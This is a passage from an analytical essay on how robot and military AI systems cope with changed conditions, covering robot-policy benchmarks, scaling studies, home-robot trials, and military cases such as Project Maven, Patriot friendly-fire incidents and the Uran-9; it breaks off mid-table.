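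Many of the best policy's failures with new objects in simulated videos came from choosing the wrong object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it headed for a familiar banana. The new objects also came with new instructions, so this test falls between changed conditions and a new task. The policy may have been able to grip the brush but not to connect the words "pink brush" with it.

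### Do the effects add up?

In the field, several conditions usually change together. On the real arm, Liao and colleagues found that the drops in performance were roughly additive. Changing the camera viewpoint and the table height together lowered the score by about the sum of the drops from each change alone. If that held generally, testers could measure each change by itself and predict the effect of combinations.

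*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some combinations of changes reduced success by far more than the separate reductions added together. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time when the testers altered the fit and position of an opening, and 92.5% when they altered an object's appearance, but only 12.5% when they did both. Cosmos Policy scored 87.5% and 99.2% on the separate changes, respectively, and 12.9% on the two together.

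That result needs some caution because the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy, perhaps through a fault in the altered scenes. The five policies differ considerably, yet all of them scored between 9% and 13% on it. A policy that always succeeded at just one of the eight tasks would score 12.5%. Other combinations did little harm. π0.5 still succeeded 86% of the time with degraded camera images and a reworded instruction together.

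The drops in success caused by separate changes are probably closest to additive when the changes are modest and leave a policy partly successful. They can't be additive when one change has reduced success to almost nothing, because a second change can't lower it much further.

### Which changes do the most damage?

Results are most consistent across studies for mild changes. Changes to clutter, surface texture, lighting, object colour or the wording of instructions usually lower scores by a few points, at least for policies that start with a high score. Extra objects do relatively little harm both in simulation and in the real ALOHA 2 tests. Liao and colleagues note that, in earlier benchmarks, policies were usually less sensitive to lighting and background texture than to the camera viewpoint or the starting positions of the robot and objects.

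The effect of changing the background is less certain. A new texture on a simulated table did not lower π0.5's performance, but on the real robot, a coloured cloth had a larger effect than soft toys. "Background" covers many kinds of change, and the two studies tested different ones.

Moving the camera, rearranging objects, and introducing objects that need a new grasp or a new name do the most damage, though their order is unsettled. On the real UR5e, object position mattered slightly more than the camera. For π0.5 in simulation, moving the target lowered success to 73% and moving the camera lowered it to zero. Changes in height did little harm on the UR5e and a great deal in LIBERO. That difference is less surprising given that the real table moved by only 2.5 centimetres, between two heights already in the policy's training data.

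Obstacles and altered timing also cause some of the largest drops in performance, but the evidence comes only from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, and a few policies handled them well.

Many of these policies do worse when someone has knocked the camera to one side than when the room has different colours and more clutter. People may find this counterintuitive, because a visitor would notice the changes to the room but could easily overlook the camera.

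### What simulation can and cannot show

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change one detail, which is difficult with a real robot. It also makes large comparisons practical. If each result in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* represents 60 runs, the main comparison took about 170,000 runs. At one minute per run, one real robot would need almost four months of continuous work.

Two of the studies directly checked whether the results carry over to real robots. The Gemini Robotics Team used a video model, Veo, as its simulator. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, Veo generates a video of what would happen, and people judge whether the robot in the video succeeded. This method ranked the kinds of change by difficulty in much the same order as the real trials did, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But the predicted rates were lower than the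 real ones, so the method was better at comparing conditions than at estimating how often a robot would succeed.

The robot company X Square Robot built a more conventional simulator, described in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). It adjusted the simulated arms until they followed the real ones to within millimetres. For a model trained only on real data, it reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, which means simulated scores account for about 71% of the variation in real ones. Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee equal success rates, because a policy could score 40 points lower on every task on a real robot without changing the correlation.

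The company tested four fine-tuned generalist policies on 44 simulated tasks, many of them harder than LIBERO's. The best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in training and 34.3% in new ones. The gaps were particularly large on tasks that required memory, language reasoning or fine handling. Depending on the task, the new conditions could combine changes to lighting, backgrounds, objects, cameras and grippers, so the overall drop doesn't show which changes caused it.

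LIBERO's percentages are best read as evidence of which changes a policy can handle in simulation, not as forecasts of how often a real robot would succeed. They also leave out some changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps mass, friction and stiffness fixed, and it represents a lost grasp by imposing the outcome instead of simulating the forces of a fall. Its results don't show how a policy would cope with a bottle that looked the same but was wet or twice as heavy.

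## Is it more tasks or more varied conditions that make a robot robust?

The case for generalist robots rests partly on the idea that a robot trained on many tasks copes better with change in each of them. If so, a household robot that has learned to wash cups, open drawers and fold towels should handle an unfamiliar towel better than a robot that has only folded towels. Several experiments at least partly support this prediction, but the number of tasks is probably not the main reason generalists do better.

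### Four possible causes

Suppose a company trains one robot on towels alone and another on 500 household tasks, and the second handles unfamiliar towels better. Shared skills could explain this. Practice picking up dropped socks can help a robot pick up a dropped towel, even if no towel fell during the towel demonstrations.

But people who record 500 tasks also tend to record them in more rooms, under more varied lighting and with more objects, so the second robot may have seen more varied conditions. It may also have started from a network trained on images and text that could distinguish a towel from a tablecloth before the first demonstration. Or it may have had a thousand hours of data, compared with two hours for the first robot.

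The company should spend its money on recording more tasks if shared skills make the robot robust, and on recording the same task in more homes if varied conditions do. To find out which is the cause, it would have to change one factor and hold the others fixed, which is hard because new tasks nearly always bring new objects and more data.

### Five hundred tasks against one

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, directly compares policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained on only one. The team trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from more than 500 tasks of its own and from public robot data. This broad first stage is called pretraining. It then fine-tuned copies of the network on one task each and compared each copy with a policy trained from scratch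 on that task alone. All the policies were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until a usable sequence of movements remains.

The people running the robot didn't know which policy was controlling it. For each arrangement of objects, they ran every policy once, in random order, so that a change in daylight couldn't favour one of them. Between runs, they rebuilt the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Each policy had 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of them.

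The table shows on how many tasks the fine-tuned copy had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

| Tasks | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
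| New and complex, real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

The first row is the best evidence that broad pretraining makes a policy more robust. These counts are a rough measure, because two policies that both usually succeed at a task in familiar conditions can't differ much there. But the gap in the combined simulated results also widened when conditions changed. On the complex simulated tasks, policies succeeded so rarely under changed conditions that few differences could show up. When the team counted completed steps instead, the fine-tuned copies were ahead on four of those five tasks in both conditions.

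In each condition, however, the fine-tuned copy did significantly worse on one simulated task. When it had to turn a cup upside down, it succeeded 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the arm never left its starting position. The team's statistics also apply only to the networks it trained, not to the training method in general.

Pretraining also reduced the data needed for each task. On the complex simulated tasks, the fine-tuned copies matched a single-task policy's performance with less than 30% of the demonstrations. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a copy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never finished the task.

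Before fine-tuning, however, when the network could still switch between tasks, it was no better overall than the single-task policies. It roughly matched them in simulation and did worse on real robots in familiar conditions. The Toyota team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have held the network back. The policies that outperformed the single-task ones had trained broadly and then specialised.

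The comparison also cannot separate the possible causes, because pretraining gave the network more tasks, more objects and far more hours of data together. When the team pretrained on only half or a quarter of its own tasks, the fine-tuned copies did worse, but dropping a task also removed its demonstrations, so less data could also explain the result. The team ran that experiment only in familiar conditions, so it provides little evidence about robustness.

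### One task in many places

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied one task at a time and varied the places and objects. They recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which a person can carry into a kitchen or an office without bringing a robot. Each task had 32 training environments, each with a different object, such as a different bottle. They tested the policy in eight new environments, with two new objects and five attempts in each.

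| Task | Success in new environments | Standard deviation between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Place a computer mouse on its mat | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Fold a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplug a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

Each of these policies had learned only one task, so learning many tasks isn't necessary for coping with new places. Four people needed only one afternoon to collect the data for the last two tasks.

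Lin and colleagues also found that variety helped without more data. When they spread the same number of demonstrations over more environments, the policy performed better in new environments. Adding demonstrations without adding environments soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with eight environment-object pairs, and at about 1,600 with 32 pairs. The team recommends around 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty.

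They found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − S ≈ βNᵅ

S is a score between 0 and 1 that gives credit for partly completed tasks, N is the number of pairs of environment and object, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. For the mouse task, S was 0.933 with 32 pairs, and the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. That is 37 times as many pairs for a shortfall from a perfect score that is 6.7 times smaller, which puts α at roughly −0.5. Halving the shortfall therefore takes nearly four times as many pairs. The law was fitted to only six data points, and Lin and colleagues left testing the prediction to future work.

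These policies did start with some general knowledge, because the part of the network that processes images came from DINOv2, a model already trained on a large collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained a network of the same size from scratch on the water-pouring task, it scored 0.03 instead of 0.90. When they used DINOv2 but kept it fixed during training, the score was zero. Varied demonstrations helped only when the network had already learned to process images and could be adapted further to the task.

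All four tasks take only a few steps, and each needed its own data. At 1,600 demonstrations per task, a robot with 100 such tasks would need 160,000. Savings like those the Toyota team measured would be a good economic reason to train on many tasks together, even if the robustness comes from something else.

### Which ingredients did π0.5 need?

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports a similar effect of variety in its generalist model of the same name. The company describes wheeled robots that put away dishes, made beds and cleaned bedroom floors in homes absent from the training data. Performance rose steadily with the number of different environments in training. With about 100 environments, the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

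The company also trained versions of the model that each left out one ingredient. The figures below are self-reported, and each averages scores for parts of the task, such as the share of objects that reached the right place.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting named objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| No data from the earlier π0 model's other robots | 67% | 49% |
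| No data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The drawer test used kinds of objects that the robot data didn't include. The two columns measure different tasks, so the model's higher score on the drawer test doesn't mean unfamiliar objects helped it.

Removing the data from many homes hurt performance most, which fits what Lin and colleagues found with single tasks. But removing data from other robots, including robots with one arm or no wheels, also hurt performance, which is evidence for shared skills. Removing web data barely affected the cleaning but made a 20-point difference with unfamiliar kinds of object. Each removal also left the model with less data, which may explain part of every drop.

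π0.5 still needed demonstrations of the kind of work it did in the tests. Its training mixture included about 400 hours of data from the same type of mobile robot, and Physical Intelligence writes that the aim was to take existing skills to new settings, not to acquire new ones.

### New kinds of object

Testing a robot on new kinds of object can show what its network learned before fine-tuning. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies with different pretraining on the same 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks with one arm. Every scene contained several objects and several places to put them, so a policy couldn't guess its task from the picture and had to use the instruction. The team then tested the policies on familiar tasks and on tasks with categories of object missing from the demonstrations.

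| Policy | Pretraining | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | None | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| PG-FM | Images and text | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| π0 | Images, text and robot data | 43.1% | 11.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | Images, text and robot data | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| π0.5 | Images, text and a broader mixture of robot data | 62.8% | 26.4% |

Every policy lost a large part of its success. Some of the drop could come from harder tasks, since the two sets of tasks aren't matched. The diffusion policy lost the fewest percentage points, but only because its success rate was very low to begin with. It was a generalist in that it had trained on all 70 tasks, but it could do almost none of them, which Wilcox and colleagues attribute to the method scaling poorly to many tasks.

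They also calculated how often a policy did the right task when it completed any task at all. If S is its success rate and D is the rate at which it completed a different task in the scene, the language-following rate is:

L = S / (S + D)

For π0.5, this rate fell from 87.6% on familiar tasks to 44.1% with new categories. The diffusion policy's rate fell from 18.9% to 12.1%. Solving the formula for D shows that π0.5 completed the wrong task in about 9% of runs on familiar tasks and about 33% with new categories. Runs in which it completed nothing rose from 28% to 40%. In about two thirds of the lost successes, therefore, the robot completed the wrong task, such as moving an apple when the instruction named another object. The arm could usually still grasp and place objects, but the network had trouble matching the new word to the new object.

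PG-FM and π0 have the same design, and the main difference is that π0 was also pretrained on a large robot dataset. In one-arm tests, that pretraining raised success by 12 percentage points on familiar tasks and by 4 on new categories. In two-arm tests, PG-FM did slightly better on average, at 30.4% against 29.6%, even though π0's data included similar two-armed robots. Training on other tasks did not reliably improve performance on the tested ones.

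GR00T-N1.6 did worse than π0 on familiar one-armed tasks but better on new categories. With two arms, it scored 26.1% on new categories, compared with 10.6% for π0. GR00T-N1.6's developers froze the part of the network that had learned from images and text so that robot training couldn't overwrite it. Wilcox and colleagues think this may have preserved the model's knowledge of objects. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result from freezing, but they used a different image model and a policy that had no instruction to follow.

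In the two-armed tests, the team also tried GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model with no training on these tasks. It moved the robot's hands by calling software commands, and succeeded in 41.2% of runs on familiar tasks and 52.4% of runs with new object categories. The rise may only reflect an easier mix of tasks, but the model's success rate didn't fall with new objects as the fine-tuned policies' did. Its weakness was physical skill. It completed 64.1% of the familiar pick-and-place tasks but 13.1% of those with moving parts such as doors.

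### Adding tasks and little else

MESA tests fairly directly whether extra tasks help. Wilcox and colleagues roughly doubled the data by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 new tasks, which used the same actions as the original 70 tasks but with different objects. The table shows success rates in percent before and after the addition.

| Test | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 43.1 → 43.4 | 62.8 → 59.0 |
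| Objects in a new part of the table | 42.2 → 54.4 | 68.6 → 69.2 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 34.0 → 33.2 | 55.4 → 53.6 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 27.5 → 28.8 | 46.7 → 45.6 |
| New categories of object | 11.6 → 8.7 | 26.4 → 23.0 |

π0 improved clearly on one test, and none of the changes for π0.5 was statistically significant. More than ten times as many tasks, then, brought almost no robustness. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on all of LIBERO's task groups had similarly little effect.

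This result doesn't rule out a benefit from shared skills. The team kept the amount of training fixed, so each policy was trained on its original demonstrations about half as often, which may have cancelled a benefit. The extra tasks also involved no new kinds of movement, and a robot might gain more from learning to push, pour and wipe than from picking up 736 kinds of object. Still, the result suggests that a long list of tasks is a poor guide to how well a robot will cope with change.

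But more demonstrations of the original tasks nearly always helped. Every demonstration in MESA takes place in a new scene with new surrounding objects, so recording more of them adds variety as well as quantity. The result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Lin and colleagues, whose policies soon stopped improving. Even so, π0.5 with ten demonstrations per task beat π0 with 100, so better pretraining helped more than a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data.

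How tasks and conditions are combined can matter as much as the number of either. Recording a new task in the same rooms as the old ones makes it harder for a network to learn the kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues found, but recording it in a laboratory used for no other task can create another such shortcut.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest claim so far about robots working in new places comes from the humanoid robot company Figure. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled the robots. Figure's results are self-reported, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that they had not yet been independently peer reviewed.

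The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, and the corners had to meet to within an inch. Partly finished work and any run in which a person stepped in for safety counted as failures. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the network in all 30 homes.

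The pretrained robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. An otherwise identical model without the pretraining completed 9% in most accounts (8.3% in Леви's), a gap too large to be due to chance over so many trials.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, 56% is a better result than it appears. A robot that handles each of 15 toys correctly 96% of the time, independently, clears the whole room only about 54% of the time. π0.5's scores include credit for each part of a job, so they can't be compared with Figure's.

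The pretraining data, which Figure calls Index, consist of videos of people doing everyday things, recorded with a phone app and wearable cameras. By Figure's count, the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it would add as many hours of data as the Toyota team's whole pretraining set in less than an hour. However, a video of a person doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need.

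Figure changed only the pretraining and kept the network design, chore data and tests the same, so the comparison is good evidence that Index helped. It doesn't show which property of Index was responsible, because Index has many tasks, many places and an enormous amount of footage. The model without Index pretraining had also learned nothing about images before its chore training. Lin and colleagues' policy did almost as badly when they trained its image network from scratch, and starting from an ordinary pretrained image model fixed that. Comparing Index with ordinary image pretraining would show how much of the gain depends on watching people.

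Helix 2.5 had also been trained on all three chores. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure's term "zero-shot" refers only to the homes and objects. Figure had fine-tuned the model on robot data for tidying, folding and bed-making that it collected elsewhere. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Helix 2.5 needed half as much of this data as the previous model, Helix 02, which had depended on data from the places where it would work. The new result is therefore real progress in coping with changed conditions, but it is not evidence about chores other than these three.

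### Can a robot do a task it never practised?

Physical Intelligence makes that further claim for a later model. In *π0.7* (2026), the company says the model performs many tasks as well as fine-tuned specialists do and shows "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that it combines skills from different tasks to solve a new one. The company's examples are using unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data, although it had folding data from other robots.

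If that holds up, training on many tasks has a benefit that varied conditions can't supply. A robot that has only seen demonstrations of washing cups won't learn to fold laundry, however many kitchens the demonstrations cover. Training on many tasks would help with the missing task, as described for the welding arm, while most of the gains in this field so far concern changed conditions.

The model still needs a lot of help. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* describes an early experiment with an air fryer in which the robot succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour rewording their instructions, it succeeded 95% of the time. Shi, one of the researchers, blamed the team's instructions for the early failures. The improvement suggests that the robot could already make the necessary movements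 but needed a clearer description of which ones to use. It also means that 5% is the better estimate of how often the robot would succeed if a customer simply asked for chips.

### Two readings of the results

Nearly all of this evidence can support an optimist's view that broad training is starting to carry over to new tasks and places, and that more data and better pretraining can fix the remaining failures. In Toyota's simulations, broad pretraining cut the demonstrations needed for new tasks by more than two thirds. π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes after training in about 100 others, and Figure's robots finished whole chores in homes they had never entered. These results come from different teams using different robots and data, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one laboratory.

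The other way to read these results is to compare the robots with a person. Someone who starts work as a cleaner can find and fold the towels in an unfamiliar house, and can also answer the door or mop up a spilled drink without more training. No robot in these tests did anything comparable. Helix 2.5 failed 44% of the time at chores it had practised, and π0.5 completed the wrong task in about a third of its one-armed MESA runs with new kinds of object. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved, according to Market Business News. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune its models, which would seldom be necessary if its robots had a human worker's range.

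The employer of a cleaner or a soldier doesn't pay again for an adult's 20 years of practice at handling objects with each new building, whereas a robot's developer may have to pay for more data each time the surroundings or the work change. So the dispute is largely about the price of removing the remaining errors. If Lin and colleagues' law holds for longer tasks, each halving of the shortfall requires data from about four times as many places, which soon becomes impractical for people carrying grippers from house to house. Figure is betting that videos of ordinary people can supply that variety far more cheaply.

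## Why is the battlefield harder than other uncontrolled settings?

A farm, a city street and a battlefield are all uncontrolled, but war adds three difficulties. An opponent looks for conditions that the machine handles badly, the machine's builders can rarely test it on a real battlefield beforehand, and the link to its operator may fail just when it needs a person's help.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

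Rain falls on a farm robot as often as the climate dictates, however well or badly the robot copes with it. In the formula for the expected error in the field, R(Q) = Σ Q(s) e(s), the frequency of each situation, Q(s), doesn't depend on the robot's failure rate in it, e(s). In war it does, because an enemy who discovers a situation in which the machine often fails will try to create that situation as often as possible. If the enemy can choose freely from a set of situations A, the expected error becomes:

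R = max e(s), for s in A

The delivery robot in the earlier example had an average success rate of 80.6% in a rainy place. Against an opponent who could cause heavy rain at will, it would succeed only 40% of the time, its rate in heavy rain. Real opponents have less control, since they first have to find the weakness, and exploiting it may take time or expose them to other weapons. But once they have found it, the robot's average success rate in tests no longer predicts much about how it will perform against them.

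An exercise with US Marines shows how quickly people can find a weakness. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, published by Task & Purpose, retells the story from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA was developing a robot to warn a squad when people approached. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected, and the robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree.

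The Marines had deliberately created a covariate shift. A person under a box is still a person, but the image looks nothing like the walking people in the training data. The network could also have fit those data by detecting either people or just the shape and movement of someone walking. An ordinary test probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because people rarely somersault towards a robot unless they are trying to fool it.

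The Marines had spent six days with the machine, longer than most enemies would have, and it was an early prototype. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said that the system exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre said that the result didn't represent what AI could do by 2023. His more lasting point is that an enemy keeps adapting. If engineers add somersaults and boxes to the training data, the next group of Marines will try something else.

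### Little chance to test beforehand

To teach a car to recognise pedestrians from a new angle, a company can film more pedestrians, but the Air Force can't do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out in its account of a failed 2021 test.

The experimental program in that test had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile at a time in data from a sensor with a slanted view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right about 25% of the time, while it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. As with other networks, the confidence figure gave no sign that the images were unfamiliar.

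No enemy had interfered. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we can't separate their effects, but a new angle alone can cause failure, as it did for π0.5 in the LIBERO simulations. Simpson blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on automatic target detection. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, but these help only if they resemble what the real sensor will record. Simpson gave his figures in a public talk without naming the program or giving the number of images, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

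More recent Air Force tests have looked at AI planning tools. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in one experiment the team saw no "hallucinations", or invented facts, in the tools' output. In other recent tests, planning algorithms had made subtle errors. Planning is a different task from recognising missiles, so neither result shows whether the 2021 problem is solved.

Weather can create the same difficulty as a new camera angle. Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects in images from drones and other sensors. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that its first algorithm went to the Middle East after six months of development and, a week into combat trials, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The Kyiv Independent, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, says that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84%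 of the time and Maven about 60%, but that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

The 80% and 60% figures cover different objects and images, so they don't show that Maven got worse. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so a fair comparison would test soldiers on the same snowy pictures. Still, a commander can't plan a winter campaign around the 60% figure. If half the images showed snow and Maven's rate on the other half was 60%, its overall rate would be 45%. An enemy who knew about the weakness could also move tanks when it snowed.

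Those rates are old, and Maven has since become a much broader system. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes its successor, the Maven Smart System, as a platform that gathers data from many sources into one display, with tools for people who choose targets. It seems to have helped US forces strike at an unprecedented rate in Iran. Its heavy use suggests that commanders find it helpful, but doesn't show how often it recognises a tank.

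### Tuning a system to its test site

Testing in one real place can also mislead. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weapon trained on images from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It may do worse in the tropics or in East Asia, even though its training data covered them. They argue that repeated tuning makes this more likely, because each time engineers adjust the system to raise its score at the test site, they may fit it more closely to that site without measuring the effect elsewhere.

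Tuning in this way can raise a test score through luck or through a real change in the system. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a system, each of which truly succeeds 80% of the time, and give each version 50 runs. The best version will score about 90% on average through luck alone, and fresh runs at the same site would bring its score back to about 80%. But suppose the engineers set a detector to ignore brown shapes because fallen leaves keep triggering it. That change makes the detector better in a European forest but worse at finding vehicles in a desert, and fresh runs at the forest test site can't reveal the desert problem.

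Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer this as an argument for stricter rules on AI weapons, not as an experimental result, and they don't estimate how large the loss would be. But it is consistent with the robot arm experiments, in which policies fitted to one arrangement of objects failed when the arrangement changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that such failures are hard to detect because people can't easily inspect how a network reaches its decisions.

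A military doesn't know where it will fight next or against whom, so it can't test its machines in every setting they might face. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries should expect systems planned in peacetime to be less capable in war. He also thinks people make this worse by assuming that a machine good at one task will be good at a closely related one.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

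The Patriot air-defence system did its main job well in the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and it counted eight engagements as successes and one as a probable success. But Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

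According to the Board, the system's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to check each target. In 30 days of war, however, the nine missiles appeared among about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

This was a label shift. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile.

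| | Missiles | Friendly flights | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined heavy attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 31% |

Crews could safely trust the software in the first case, but in the second it would raise an alarm about a friendly aircraft nearly one time in three.

The real system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005% of them. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,000 independent flights without a mistake to show beforehand that the rate was lower than this. That is about 50% more flights than there were in the whole war, so no peacetime exercise could have provided enough.

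The Tornado's loss had several more causes, according to the British Ministry of Defence's findings (Flight International, 2004). The Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working. The Ministry also blamed the training of the battery's new operators and the Patriot's classification criteria, which it thought much too loose for the known Iraqi threat. The US investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), put more weight on the transponder's failure and concluded that the operators had followed the rules and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

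The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, not because of jamming. Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended, helps only if they have information the software lacks. A crew with no link to other radars or headquarters has little to check the software's output against.

One of the problems had shown up in training before the war. The Board wrote that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

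After the F/A-18 was lost, US commanders quickly barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*, and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports a similar loss in March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s without killing anyone. Some accounts blame a Patriot and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The cause was still under investigation when the article appeared, so the incident can't yet count as evidence about automation.

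### When the link fails

Remote control lets a person supply judgement that a machine lacks, such as recognising that an enemy is surrendering, but only while the link works. The Uran-9, a Russian ground vehicle the size of a small tank, relied on such a link in Syria. Andrei Anisimov of the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute presented the results of the trials there at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* made them widely known.

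The vehicle's stated range was about 2,800 metres. Task & Purpose reports that among low-rise buildings, operators could control it reliably only within 300 to 500 metres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Buildings block radio signals, so a range measured over open ground probably doesn't hold in a town, even without jamming. At 300 metres, the operators were also within range of enemy rifles, which defeats much of the purpose of controlling a vehicle remotely.

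The blog btvtinfo (2019) published a translated list of faults. The main gun fired late six times and also failed, the launch circuits for the anti-tank missiles had eight faults, and the thermal sight failed twice. The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable when the robot was moving. A robot with more skills would have had these mechanical and electrical faults too.

Most accounts of the trials rely on Anisimov's talk, so their agreement adds little evidence. But he worked for the ministry that had commissioned the vehicle and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. Task & Purpose reported about six months later that Russia had moved to adopt the Uran-9 anyway. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says the vehicle has a limited ability to act without a signal and that one later broke down before seeing combat.

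Designers have to decide beforehand what a vehicle should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it stops, the enemy may destroy or capture it. If it drives back the way it came, it needs to navigate by itself, perhaps without satellite positioning. If an armed vehicle continues its mission, it has to make decisions that were meant for a person. Even a minute without a signal can be serious during a fight, though it may matter little when the vehicle is parked.

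Ground robots in Ukraine face the same choice, but they must also cope with deliberate jamming. Hills, trees and buildings block their signals more easily than those of aircraft. Mud adds a concept shift because the wheels slip and the vehicle moves less far than its software predicts. An operator watching by camera can correct for this until the picture disappears or the vehicle gets stuck. Use of ground robots has grown despite the bad ground, with a record number of missions in October 2026, a month of autumn rain. But the ministry's totals don't show how many vehicles its units lost to mud or jamming.

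A supplier can also restrict a link. According to Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*, SpaceX set a speed limit of about 160 kilometres per hour for moving Starlink and Starshield satellite terminals. President Zelensky said such limits effectively prevented Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working against Russian attack drones. A supply robot never drives that fast, but its operators also depend on a company's terms.

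### Good trials and poor first results in Ukraine

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone that flies into its target and explodes. Its software can pick out a target by itself, and once the pilot confirms it, the drone completes the attack alone. Its reported results differ widely. Militarnyi's *WELT* gives Helsing's figure from military trials and another from a Ukrainian document obtained by the newspaper WELT. Kyiv Post describes a November 2025 presentation by the German Defence Ministry, and *ВСУ подтвердили использование немецких барражирующих боеприпасов HX-2*, on the Russian defence site VPK.name, cites a later figure from The New York Times.

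| Setting | Result | Origin of the figure |
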